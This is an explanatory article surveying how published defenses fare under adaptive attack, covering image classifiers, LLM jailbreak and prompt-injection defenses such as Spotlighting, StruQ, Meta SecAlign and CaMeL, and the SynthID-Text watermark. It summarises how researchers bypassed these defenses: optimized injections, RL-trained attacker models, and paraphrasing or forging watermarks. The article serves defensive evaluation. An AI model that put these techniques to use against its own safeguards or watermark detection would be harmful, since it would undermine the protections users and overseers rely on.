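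New code in late May changed about 300 lines of the program, and the paper described none of those changes either. Carlini disabled one line and the defense failed again.

Research code is often messy, and a bug in a public release doesn't prove that the idea behind it is bad. But reviewers had accepted a specific method and its results. Each repair produced a different defense, which nobody had reviewed and which needed a new adaptive attack. Someone who built Sabre from the published description would have got the version without the rounding, which fell to 0%.

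Carlini also asked the chairs for help in obtaining the code, a much smaller request than a retraction, but without success. His account is one-sided, and the chairs may have had little power over authors whose paper they had already accepted. The correction eventually appeared in a blog post and a preprint.

Carlini has since offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks an image-classifier defense from one of the four top security conferences before he does. He excluded machine-learning conferences because they publish too many of these defenses.

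### What has held up

Adversarial training is the main defense that survived. Athalye's team could not refute its claims in 2018, and Tramèr's team still used it as the standard that other defenses failed to meet. By 2024, the best adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public benchmark, kept more than 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at almost the same ε at which the 2018 model kept 47%.

Those newer percentages come mostly from a standard set of attacks, so they are upper limits. Tramèr's team compared its results with those of AutoAttack, the best automated tool of the time, on the four defenses both had tested. AutoAttack only partly defeated two that the team broke completely. Adversarially trained models are simpler targets than most of those defenses and show fewer signs of gradient masking, which is a reason to expect a smaller gap, but there may still be one.

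Adversarial training takes far more computing than standard training, because the developer has to attack the model repeatedly while it learns, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary images. The method also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A model trained to resist small changes to every pixel may do badly when an attacker makes large changes to a few.

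Because of these drawbacks, researchers keep looking for defenses that need less computation. *A Combination of Noise and Bilateral Filters Achieve Supralinear and Scalable Adversarial Robustness in CNNs*, a 2026 paper, calls adversarial training powerful but computationally intensive, and proposes adding noise to an image and smoothing it before classification. Several of the broken 2018 defenses also used random changes and image clean-up. The new method may still work, and its designers offer a theory of why the two steps help each other, but the first thing to look for in such a paper is an attack that goes through the filter and averages over the noise.

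Certified defenses have lasted for a different reason. They come with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer, so a cleverer attack can't refute them unless the proof or the code contains a mistake. The best known is randomized smoothing, from ICML 2019. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the label the model gives most often. If that label wins at least a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, no change smaller than

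R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can overturn the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, R is about 0.64.

That guarantee is smaller than it sounds. R measures the total change to an image as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its color values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and an attacker who shifts each by 0.031, the usual limit in the 2018 tests, produces a total change of about 1.7. To guarantee safety against a change that large with the same noise, the model would have to give the same answer on about 99.97% of the copies. More noise extends the guarantee but hides more of the picture, so certified models often lose considerable accuracy on ordinary images.

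The defenses that lasted come from both machine learning and security conferences. The standard form of adversarial training appeared at ICLR in 2018, as did the seven defenses that relied on gradient masking. PixelDP, an early certified defense, appeared in 2019 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which later accepted AI-Guardian and Sabre.

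## Did defenses for language models fare better as conference papers than as preprints or products?

Conference papers did slightly better than products in the largest re-test so far, but every defense failed. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time. Seven of the twelve had appeared at conferences. The others were a preprint, an online guide and three products. The re-test came out as a preprint in October 2025 and later passed review at USENIX Security 2026.

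### The twelve defenses

RPO and Circuit Breakers target jailbreaks, and the other ten mainly target prompt injections. The last column gives the success rate of an automated attack that Nasr's team tailored to each defense. Where the team tried several models, the figure is for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MELON.

| Defense | What it does | First appeared | Later venue | Re-tested success rate |
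|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off untrusted outside text, for example with delimiters | Preprint, 2024 | CAMLIS 2024 | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Web guide, 2023 | None | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt tuned against known attacks | Preprint, 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to break off harmful answers | Preprint, 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 | 100% |
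| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Preprint, 2024 | USENIX Security 2025 | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Does the same with a newer training method | Preprint, 2025 | None | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters what the model reads | Product, 2024 | None | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters what the model reads | Product, 2025 | None | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters what the model reads | Preprint, 2024 | ACL 2025 | 71% |
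| Model Armor | Filters what the model reads | Google product | None | 90% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether outside text distracts a second model | Preprint, 2025 | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2025 | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares | Preprint, 2025 | ICML 2025 | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

CAMLIS is a conference on applied machine learning in security, and ACL is the leading conference on language processing.

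Most of the original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero. Meta SecAlign reported a rate of 2% on AgentDojo, compared with 96% in the re-test.

Of the defenses published at security conferences, DataSentinel gives the most reason to doubt that publication there indicates a rigorous evaluation. Its designers trained it with adaptive attackers in mind, tested it against adaptive attacks, and reported that it missed almost none of them. It would have passed an audit that checked only whether a paper considered an adaptive attacker. The defense instructs a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the outside text, and treats a failure to repeat the key as a sign of an attack. Nasr's team trained an attacking model, which found text that changed the main model's task without making the key check fail. The main model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy,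 about as well as a model with no defense.

The figures in the table are not comparable across defenses. An attack on StruQ succeeded if it made the model print a fixed phrase, while an attack on PIGuard had to make an agent take an action the user never asked for, such as sending an email. The second task is usually harder. The benchmarks, models and attack methods differ too, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is stronger than StruQ.

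Nasr's team picked defenses to cover a range of techniques rather than to sample each venue's papers. Nearly every result was also above 90%, so even a real difference in quality between venues would be hard to see.

### Seven defenses under the same attack

Seven of the defenses allow a narrower comparison because they faced the same automated search on scenarios from AgentDojo. An AI model proposed injections and revised them based on the agent's responses, making up to 800 attempts per scenario. "Tasks completed" is the share of ordinary jobs the agent still finished when nobody attacked it.

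| Defense | Source | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Conference | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| PIGuard | Conference | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | Conference | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Web guide | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
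| Protect AI | Product | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Product | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Product | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks on the defenses from the three conference papers succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 91% for the three products. On GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the averages were 56% and 71%.

That edge comes from only three defenses of each kind. The team used 80 scenarios, so a rate near 90% has a standard error of about √(0.9 × 0.1 / 80), or 3.4 points. On Gemini, only PIGuard clearly beat the products, and it did so by blocking so much that the agent finished barely half as many ordinary jobs. The ranking also changes with the model, since Spotlighting was the weakest defense on Gemini and the strongest on GPT-5 Mini.

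The fixed attack alone would have misled a reader in two ways. On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON stopped it completely, but they did worse against adaptive attacks. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded even with no defense, so a designer who tested only on that model could have reported a 0% attack success rate for any defense, even one that did nothing.

Some defenses did slow the attack. On Gemini, the search typically needed 13 attempts to find its first working injection against the undefended agent, 14 against Spotlighting and 46 against PIGuard. The 33 extra attempts against PIGuard might expose an attacker who has to test injections on the victim's own system, but they would not stop one who can test on a private copy.

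Nasr's team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For several defenses, participants attacked the same scenario with and without the defense, and the defended agent sometimes did worse than the undefended one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. On a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% succeeded with MELON and 11.1% without it. Participants varied widely in skill and effort, so these percentages are weak evidence of how strong a defense is.

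### Did the attackers have unfair advantages?

Some of these attackers had a lot of information about the defenses. The search used against the filters had access to each filter's confidence score, which a stranger writing a malicious email would not normally get. The attacking models trained by reinforcement learning received the method section of each defense's paper.

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, it is fair to assume that an attacker knows how a defense works. MELON gives a rough idea of how much that knowledge matters, because the defense assumes that the attacker doesn't know about its second run of the agent. In a test on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 95% of the time with knowledge of MELON's design, and still succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON.

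The choice of defenses is a better reason for caution. Nasr's team, five of whom had helped design a system called CaMeL, left out CaMeL and other systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any outside text. They explain that the attack would be certain to fail in most of their scenarios, and that these systems work for only some tasks. Those reasons are sensible, but the "twelve out of twelve" result therefore excludes the designs most likely to survive.

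They did not spare their own work, however. Chawin Sitawarin had co-designed StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff had written the guide to Prompt Sandwiching.

### An earlier warning

Some of these failures were public months earlier. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defenses for AI agents and achieved attack success rates above 50% against all of them. The preprint came out in March, and the paper appeared in April in Findings of NAACL, a secondary volume of a language-processing conference. One of the eight defenses was the Protect AI filter that Nasr's team bypassed in October. Others used delimiters or repeated the user's request, much like Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

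The experiment used two small open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 100 test cases. In half the cases the attacker tried to make the agent cause direct harm, such as by making a payment, and in the other half to make it steal data. Ordinary injections worked 56% of the time on the undefended Vicuna agent, and the best defense cut this to 12%. On the undefended Llama agent, ordinary injections worked only 9% of the time.

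Then the researchers optimized an extra string of text against each defense. The Protect AI filter had caught 61% of the ordinary injections, but only 1% of the optimized ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

Two of the defenses were built to stop optimized strings, so their results show how much adapting the attack to the defense added. One paraphrases outside text before the agent reads it, which should scramble any carefully chosen wording. When Zhan and colleagues optimized strings against the undefended Llama agent and then switched on the paraphrasing, 8% of the attacks worked, compared with 54% when they optimized the strings to account for the paraphrasing. A designer who tested the defense only with a strong existing attack would have seen the 8% and had some reason to think the defense worked.

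The attacker in these tests had full access to the agent, the defense and the prompts, which is more than most real attackers have. The team attacked each defense alone, although a company might well combine several. They also didn't measure how much the defenses interfere with ordinary use. On the other hand, they optimized their strings only to control the agent's first step. Stealing data takes two steps, so a better attack would probably have done more damage.

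### Defenses that restrict what an agent can do

AutoDojo, a benchmark released in June 2026, includes the defenses that Nasr's team skipped. AgentDojo comes with fixed attacks, and AutoDojo adds an AI model that rewrites them for each agent and defense. The model's only feedback is whether each attempt worked. The researchers tested ten defenses: two that change the prompt, four filters, and four that limit the agent's actions.

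Defenses that limit actions work differently from defenses that recognize attacks. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize an email, and the email contains hidden instructions to forward the user's bank statements. A filter has to detect that the text is malicious. A system like CaMeL first turns the user's request into a plan with two steps, reading the email and summarizing it. Nothing in the email can add a third step, however it is worded. Progent, another of the four, applies a policy that restricts which tools the agent may use.

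On GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, AutoDojo's adaptive attacks succeeded 52% of the time with no defense. The filter PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack, but 28% of AutoDojo's got through. DataFilter, another filter, let through 13% of fixed attacks and 33% of AutoDojo's. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against Progent and about 6% against DRIFT, both of which restrict actions.

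PIGuard was an ACL paper and DRIFT a NeurIPS paper, while Progent was still a preprint. CaMeL, the most effective defense overall, started as a preprint in 2025 and appeared at IEEE SaTML in 2026. So how a defense works was a much better guide to its effectiveness than where it was published.

The stronger protection reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, DRIFT lowered that share from 70% to 46%. CaMeL caused the largest drop on four of the five models tested. Progent lowered the share by at most seven percentage points.

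The remaining risk depends heavily on what the user asks for. If a user says exactly what to do, such as changing an address to one given in the request, hidden instructions have to look out of place. But if a user asks an agent to carry out everything on an online to-do list, the agent is supposed to take instructions from outside text, and an attacker can add an item. On GPT-4o mini, attacks on agents with PIGuard succeeded 17% of the time for fully specified requests and 54% of the time for open-ended ones. Progent and DRIFT kept the rate at or below 11% for both kinds, partly because they often allow only reading when a request leaves the action open, which can leave the user's task undone.

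AutoDojo's attacks are also weaker than those in the October 2025 re-test. Each gets only six rounds of revision, and against some weak defenses they did worse than the fixed attacks, so the 8% for Progent is a minimum. Still, there is reason to expect these designs to last longer than filters, because better wording can't give an attacker access to a tool that the policy forbids. The attacker would have to find a gap in the policy or do harm with the tools it allows.

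### What preprints change

All seven conference papers in the re-test were first released as preprints, so whether a paper counts as a preprint or a conference paper depends partly on timing. StruQ went online in February 2024, and people could read it, use it and build on it for 18 months before it appeared at USENIX Security in August 2025.

Meta SecAlign attracted users even faster. Its first version came out in July 2025, along with models that anyone could download, and its license allows commercial use. On the project's code page, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues reported 10,000 downloads in three months. A download doesn't mean the model was deployed, and many of the people who downloaded it were probably researchers. But they chose the model without any reviewers' judgment to go on.

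Preprints also make successful attacks public sooner. Nasr's team published its attack on Meta SecAlign about three months after the defense appeared. Waiting for USENIX Security 2026 would have delayed the warning to users by another ten months. Peer-reviewed defenses didn't last longer than the others. DataSentinel, MELON, PIGuard and StruQ all appeared at conferences between May and August 2025, and all four had been broken by October.

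Preprints can also correct the conference record. SecAlign passed review at CCS 2025 with a claim that it barely affected a model's usefulness. The preprint on its successor, *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B and found that the share of AgentDojo tasks the agent completed fell from 60% to 6%. The attack success rate was 0%, but this is weak evidence of security when the agent completes so few tasks.

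The team traced much of the problem to the training data. SecAlign's training examples always put the malicious instruction at the end of the outside text, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request. The new version puts about half of the malicious instructions at the beginning. With that change and training answers written by the model itself, the agent completed 84% of its tasks, more than the undefended model.

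Several of the same people designed both SecAlign and Meta SecAlign, so the team was correcting its own claim. Earlier tests of such defenses had mostly used models with about eight billion parameters, and reviewers at CCS could have found the fault only by asking for a much larger experiment.

### Which version did you read?

Two people who cite the same preprint may have different claims in mind, because a preprint can change many times, while a conference paper has one official text.

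Meta SecAlign's original title called the model "A Secure Foundation LLM Against Prompt Injection Attacks." In an update dated October 28, 2025, Chen and colleagues began counting a test case as a failure if any of their attacks succeeded on it, a stricter rule that experts on image defenses had recommended years earlier. By September 2026 the paper had a new title, "Training LLMs against Prompt Injection for Robust Agents," and a much franker account of its limits.

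That later version cites Nasr's results and says the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks." It also reports the designers' own test, in which they used an optimizer with full access to the model to make it follow injected instructions. The attack succeeded 47% of the time against the defended 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 98% against the undefended one. The paper still includes the headline figure of about 2% on AgentDojo, and its conclusion still calls the model "robust and powerful enough for secure agentic use," which gives a very different impression from the limitations.

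Two of Meta SecAlign's designers have since worked on a successor, *SecOPD* (2026). According to its abstract, adaptive attacks still succeed nearly 100% of the time against models trained to resist prompt injection. The paper attributes this to the training method, which scores each answer as a whole and so can't teach the model which words made the answer unsafe. This is a better response than Sabre's designers gave when their image defense failed, because other researchers can test the explanation. Outsiders will still need to test SecOPD with adaptive attacks designed for it.

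### When the attack has the bug

Designers don't always concede that their defenses are broken, and their objections sometimes have merit. A 2024 preprint proposing an image defense was quickly followed by a break and then a rebuttal.

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed showing a classifier several versions of each image at different resolutions and combining predictions from several of its layers. An attacker would then have to fool many partial views at once. With adversarial training added, they reported robust accuracy of about 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100, which would have beaten the best earlier results by 5 and 9 percentage points. They also showed that attacks on the model produced changes a person could recognize as the target object, which seemed to be good evidence that the gradients were meaningful and that the defense wasn't hiding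 them.

The work was a preprint and a NeurIPS workshop poster, and review for workshops is usually lighter than for the main conference. Before the end of the year, other researchers had posted an attack. They found that the defense's randomness and the way it combined predictions caused severe gradient masking. Their attack, which could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, reportedly cut robust accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100.

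In January 2025, Fort replied in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack code had let changes reach 20 times its intended limit, or 160/255 (about 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1). That is more than the gray-square attack needs, so no defense could survive an attacker who was free to make changes that large everywhere in the image.

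The 4% and 1% figures therefore don't count as a break within the stated threat model. But Fort claims only that the defense keeps "non-trivial robustness" against an attack that respects the limit, which is far short of the best result in the field. The bug also doesn't explain the gradient masking, which would inflate the original accuracy even if the first attack made the defense look too weak.

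The exchange took less than six months and happened mostly in preprints. Neither side had to wait for a conference deadline, and nobody checked the attack code before its results began to circulate. A simple check would have been to subtract each original image from the altered one and see whether any pixel value had changed by more than 8/255.

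## How are defenses in science journals tested?

Two prominent defense papers in science journals report only light attacks on their own methods, although both teams made many careful measurements. One proposed a defense against jailbreaks in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and the other described Google's text watermark in *Nature*. Journal referees can ask for new experiments over many months, which could lead to harder tests than at a conference, but these two papers are not evidence of that.

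### Reminding a chatbot to be responsible

*Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) proposed one of the simplest defenses for a chatbot. The chatbot's operator places each user's message between two short reminders to be responsible and avoid harmful or misleading content. The idea comes from psychology, where reminders help people stick to what they meant to do. The defense requires no training or access to the model's internals, so a company that builds on another company's chatbot can use it too.

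The paper appeared in December 2023 in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a specialist journal from the publisher of *Nature*. It used models that are now several generations old, but its main type of test remained common. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers typically test such defenses against a fixed set of attacks or with weak optimizers.

Xie's team started with 76 jailbreak prompts from a public website and dropped two that needed manual work. Of the rest, they kept the 58 that succeeded more than 20% of the time against ChatGPT without the reminder. They combined each prompt with ten harmful requests, such as writing fake news or a blackmail letter, and ran the resulting 580 attacks five times each. With the reminder, the average attack success rate on ChatGPT fell from 67.21% to 19.34%.

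| Model | Attack success rate, no reminder | Attack success rate, with reminder | Requests that no prompt unlocked, no reminder | Requests that no prompt unlocked, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67% | 19% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 5% | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Vicuna 13B | 87% | 70% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 5% | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The last two columns count a request as safe only if every attack on it fails. Even with the reminder, between 8% and 29% of the prompts (roughly 5 to 17 of the 58) worked on ChatGPT for each request, so someone who tried the whole public list would have got all ten requests answered. The reminder helped more on GPT-4, where it made four more requests safe from every prompt on the list.

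Starting with jailbreaks that work on the undefended model is reasonable, but nobody had picked these 58 prompts for their success against the reminder. The team also reused them on GPT-4 and Llama 2, whereas a real attacker would have looked for prompts that suited those models. The low starting success rates on those two models are therefore weak evidence of how hard they were to jailbreak.

### Two attacks written by hand

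Xie and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knew about the reminder could get around it, a question missing from many conference papers on backdoor defenses. They wrote two variants of the jailbreaks that tried to cancel the reminder, ran them on ChatGPT, and found that the defense generally still worked.

They also noticed that the two variants had different success rates despite meaning nearly the same thing, and left the reason to future research. This difference strongly suggested that an attacker should try hundreds of wordings and keep the best.

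The team had already used this kind of search to improve the defense. In each of up to ten rounds, GPT-4 reviewed jailbreaks that had got past the reminder, suggested why they worked, and rewrote the reminder. The researchers ran this process on a separate set of 37 jailbreak prompts and ten requests, so they didn't fit the improved reminder to the test. A similar loop that rewrote the jailbreaks would have been a much harder test than two variants written by hand.

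The paper also reports an attack that the reminder mostly failed to stop. The researchers tested privacy by trying to make ChatGPT reveal email addresses from a public collection of messages from the energy company Enron. For addresses at Enron, the reminder cut the success rate of a single-prompt jailbreak from 63% to 21%. A multistep attack that other researchers published earlier in 2023 still succeeded 80% of the time, down from 93%. An attempt counted as a success if ChatGPT gave an address, and the address was correct in 46% of attempts.

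Xie's team deserves credit for reporting the 80% and suggesting which part of the multistep attack had weakened the reminder. An adaptive attacker would have started from that suggestion.

### Comparisons, side effects and reruns

The researchers mainly compared their defense with no defense at all. This was partly excusable in 2023, when they could write that nobody had yet worked out how to defend against these jailbreaks. They also compared versions of their own method. Putting a reminder both before and after the user's message worked better than putting it in only one of those places, and a praising tone did slightly better than the other tones. These comparisons help explain why the method works, but they don't show whether a different kind of defense would work better.

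To check for side effects, the team ran ChatGPT on 12 standard language tasks. Most scores moved by less than three points out of 100, and the largest drop was about four points, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. None of the tasks was designed to include harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how a particular poison affects the body. A reminder to be responsible seems most likely to cause needless refusals on questions like these. The researchers acknowledged they couldn't assess the effect on every type of question.

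The paper does well on reproducibility. The team released its code and data, named the exact version of every model, and checked answers by hand when two automatic judges disagreed. Repeated runs on ChatGPT gave a standard deviation of only 0.37 percentage points, though this measures variation across reruns of the same 580 attacks. The headline result comes from a dated commercial model, which outsiders can test only while a company still offers it, but anyone can repeat the experiments on Vicuna and Llama 2.

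Nasr's team did not re-test the reminder, but their adaptive attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which also adds a safety prompt. The 98% doesn't carry over directly, because RPO chooses its wording differently and the re-test used newer models. But both defenses depend on the model following a safety instruction while an attacker tries to make it do otherwise, so the RPO result gives some idea of how the reminder would fare.

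### How Google's watermark works

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company check whether its model wrote a passage. Attackers may want to remove the pattern, as when a student hands in a chatbot's essay as their own. Others may want to forge it to make disinformation appear to come from a trusted company's model.

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, described Google's watermark, SynthID-Text, in *Nature*, in October 2024. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally picks each one at random from the likely candidates. SynthID-Text changes how it picks:

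1. A secret key and the previous four tokens determine several sets of scores. Each set gives every possible next token a 0 or a 1.
2. The model draws a number of candidates in the usual way, say eight.
3. The candidates compete in pairs, and the one with the higher score goes through. Chance decides ties. Each round uses a different set of scores.
4. The model writes the token that wins the last round.

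A detector with the key can recompute all the scores for a passage and take the average:

score = (1 / mT) × sum over tokens t and rounds ℓ of g_ℓ(x_t)

Here T is the number of tokens, m is the number of rounds, and g_ℓ(x_t) is the score of token x_t in round ℓ. Ordinary text averages about 0.5. Watermarked text averages more, because winners tend to have high scores. If the two tokens in a first-round pair differ, the winner scores 1 unless both score 0, which happens a quarter of the time. If one next word is so likely that both candidates are the same, the round has no effect. The watermark is therefore easier to detect in long, open-ended answers than in short factual ones.

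Dathathri's team compared this method with the best earlier watermark of each of two types and kept the rest of the system the same, so any difference came from the tournament. This comparison was fairer than those in many defense papers. On unaltered text, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than either earlier watermark. Google also sent some live traffic from its Gemini chatbot to a watermarked model and compared users' ratings of about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01%, well within chance.

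Outsiders can't repeat the Gemini experiment, but the team also tested open models, published the data from a smaller comparison by human raters, and released the code, as Google DeepMind (2024) had promised that May.

The researchers acknowledged that watermarks of this kind are vulnerable to "stealing, spoofing and scrubbing," which means learning the hidden pattern, forging it and removing it. They added that paraphrasing weakens the watermark, and put their own tests of edits and paraphrases in the supplement. The publisher's press release, posted by Nature Asia, repeated the warning about paraphrasing. Nature's editorial *AI watermarking must be watertight to be effective* (2024) described robustness as a remaining challenge.

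Removing this watermark isn't strictly a break, because its designers never claimed to prevent removal. But the main text gives no figure for how easy removal is, which a company would need before relying on a watermark.

### Removing the watermark

Independent researchers supplied figures within two months. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) ran watermarked passages of about 1,000 tokens through an existing paraphrasing model. They set the detector to wrongly flag only one ordinary text in 1,000, and counted the watermark as removed only if an automatic measure found that the paraphrase kept the meaning. More than 90% of the attempts succeeded.

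The same paraphraser succeeded only 2% and 26% of the time against two older watermarks. SynthID-Text had outperformed a watermark from the same family as these two on unaltered text in the *Nature* paper, but that advantage did not carry over to paraphrased text. One reason is that the older type of watermark can distort the model's choice of words to leave a stronger signal. Google avoided this distortion in Gemini to preserve quality.

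Jovanović and colleagues also criticized the paraphrasing test in the paper's supplement. The test used a measure that averages over all detector settings, including ones with far too many false alarms to be practical, and it did not check the quality of the paraphrased text.

Other teams confirmed the weakness. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID*, found that paraphrasing watermarked text, translating it into another language and back, or mixing it with other text could make the watermark much harder to detect. They had a reason to emphasize the original watermark's faults because they were proposing an improved one, but their findings agree with those of Jovanović's team.

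The broadest comparison is in *MarkSec*, where Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five removal attacks on six watermarks. One attack used a language model to rewrite the passage. On web text, it removed SynthID-Text from between 81% and 97% of the passages in which the detector had found it, depending on which model had written them. For the other five watermarks, the figures ranged from 67% to 100%. SynthID-Text is therefore not unusually weak, and the results fit the *Nature* paper's statement that editing weakens this whole class of watermarks.

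Li's team also checked whether the attacked text was still usable, which changed the ranking of the attacks. The next table covers SynthID-Text on two of the models.

| Attack | Passages with a detected watermark | Watermark removed | Removed, and text passed the quality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a language model | 192 | 178 | 170 |
| Editing individual tokens | 191 | 186 | 49 |

Token editing removed slightly more watermarks but usually failed the quality check. A team that counted only removals would have ranked it first.

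Two features of the study may make SynthID-Text look weaker than it is. It used another group's version of the code with a simple detector, whereas Dathathri's team mostly used a better-performing one that learns from examples. The researchers also relied on an AI judge for quality. *Sandcastles in the Storm*, which studied a different removal attack that makes hundreds of small edits, found that automatic judges assessed the edits correctly only 77% of the time. That attack removed watermarks in 26% of cases, but only 10% once people had checked the quality. Rewriting a whole passage is probably more effective than making many small edits, but human checks might lower Li's figures too.

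The study also found that the detector often missed the watermark even without an attack. On a second dataset of everyday instructions, it found the watermark in only 113 of 200 unaltered passages.

### Forging the watermark

Forgery was harder at first. According to Jovanović and colleagues, nobody had studied the risk of forgery for SynthID-Text, so they tried an attack they had developed for older watermarks, which learns the hidden pattern from a large collection of watermarked answers. With 30,000 answers, the attack had fooled detectors for older watermarks more than 80% of the time, but it succeeded only 4% of the time against SynthID-Text. With 90,000 answers, the rate rose to 15%.

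The longer context explains much of this resistance. The scores depend on the previous four tokens, so an attacker has to learn the pattern for an enormous number of combinations. But the longer context also makes the pattern easier to remove, because changing one token alters its own scores and those of the next four. A light rewrite can therefore disrupt the pattern throughout a passage.

Jovanović's team did not adapt their attack to SynthID-Text and said that a better attack might work better. Ten months later, An, Park and colleagues (2025) reported in *DITTO* much higher success rates with a different method. They trained a small model on watermarked text until it picked up traces of the watermark, then transferred those traces to another model's output. The next table shows how often a detector with a nominal false alarm rate of 1% accepted each kind of text as watermarked. The ranges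 cover two pairs of models.

| Type of text | Creative writing | Book reports |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 6% to 15% | 7% to 9% |
| Forged SynthID-Text watermark | 84% to 89% | 6% to 13% |

The attack worked very well on creative writing and had almost no effect on book reports. An and colleagues discuss the creative-writing results at length and include the book reports only in a comparison with a simpler attack. They conclude that the method has a "universal ability" to imitate such patterns, which their book-report results contradict. Attack papers, like defense papers, can overstate their findings by emphasizing a favorable dataset.

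The detector should have flagged about 1% of the text without a watermark, but the first row of the table shows that it flagged at least six times as much, which makes every forgery look somewhat more successful. Both teams tested small open models rather than Gemini. The evidence so far suggests that forging a SynthID-Text watermark is possible under some conditions, while removing one is easy for anyone with a good paraphrasing tool.

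### Four less prominent papers

Two prominent papers can't represent journals in general. The four below cover defenses or safety training and are free to read in PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's archive of journal papers. They turned up in a search and are not a random sample, so they can illustrate what passes journal review but not how often such papers pass. None comes from PNAS or *Science Advances*.

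*An enhanced ensemble defense framework for boosting adversarial robustness*, from April 2025, proposes a defense for systems that detect intruders in network traffic. It combines three changes to training with a separate model that cleans each input before classification. On the four points of comparison:

- **Adaptive testing.** The researchers created attacks on a substitute classifier and used them against the real one. Attacks made this way take no account of the cleaning step, and PixelDefend, which also cleaned its inputs, failed once attackers did so.
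- **Baselines.** The paper compares the system before and after the defense. That shows whether the whole package helps against these attacks, but it can't show whether the package beats the best earlier defense.
- **Reproducibility.** The traffic data is public, so other researchers can at least start from the same examples.
- **Later breaks.** An outsider who wanted to test the claim would first need to build the attack that includes the cleaning step.

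*The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* describes medical language models trained to resist jailbreaks. The developers ran a static test, using ten styles of jailbreak from a public benchmark. The attack success rate for the two largest models was below 9%, clearly lower than for their base models. The developers also reported that one of the smaller models did worse than its base model, with an average rate of 22% compared with 17%.

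Their comparison with the original models is sound because it isolates the effect of the extra training. They also measured needless refusals and found very few. But they say the results support using larger models in critical environments. A fixed list of jailbreaks is weak support for that advice, since a hospital's chatbot may face people who keep trying new ones.

The other two papers contain outdated accounts of earlier defenses. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, from August 2025, repeats the original finding that a 2018 defense, which crops, compresses or rebuilds images, was surprisingly effective against three attacks. Athalye's team had reduced the method's accuracy to 0% seven years earlier, so a reader who relied on that passage could choose a broken defense.

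*Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size* (January 2025) lists gradient masking as a common approach to defense, but gradient masking is a flaw in a defense. The mistake does little harm to the paper, which is about a faster form of adversarial training, but a referee who knew the literature on broken image defenses would probably have corrected it.

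### What referees asked for

Published referee reports could show whether anyone asked for a defense to be tested against a better attack. *Nature Communications* releases such reports, including those for *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, but that paper is about attacks, so its referees had no defense to question. The file also leaves out earlier rounds of review at another journal. The first referee writes that the revised paper addresses most of the earlier concerns, but readers can't see what those concerns were.

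A defense paper that moved between journals in the same way could also be missing its first-round referee reports. Referees often ask for major new experiments in that round, so a request for an adaptive attack might appear only in the missing reports.

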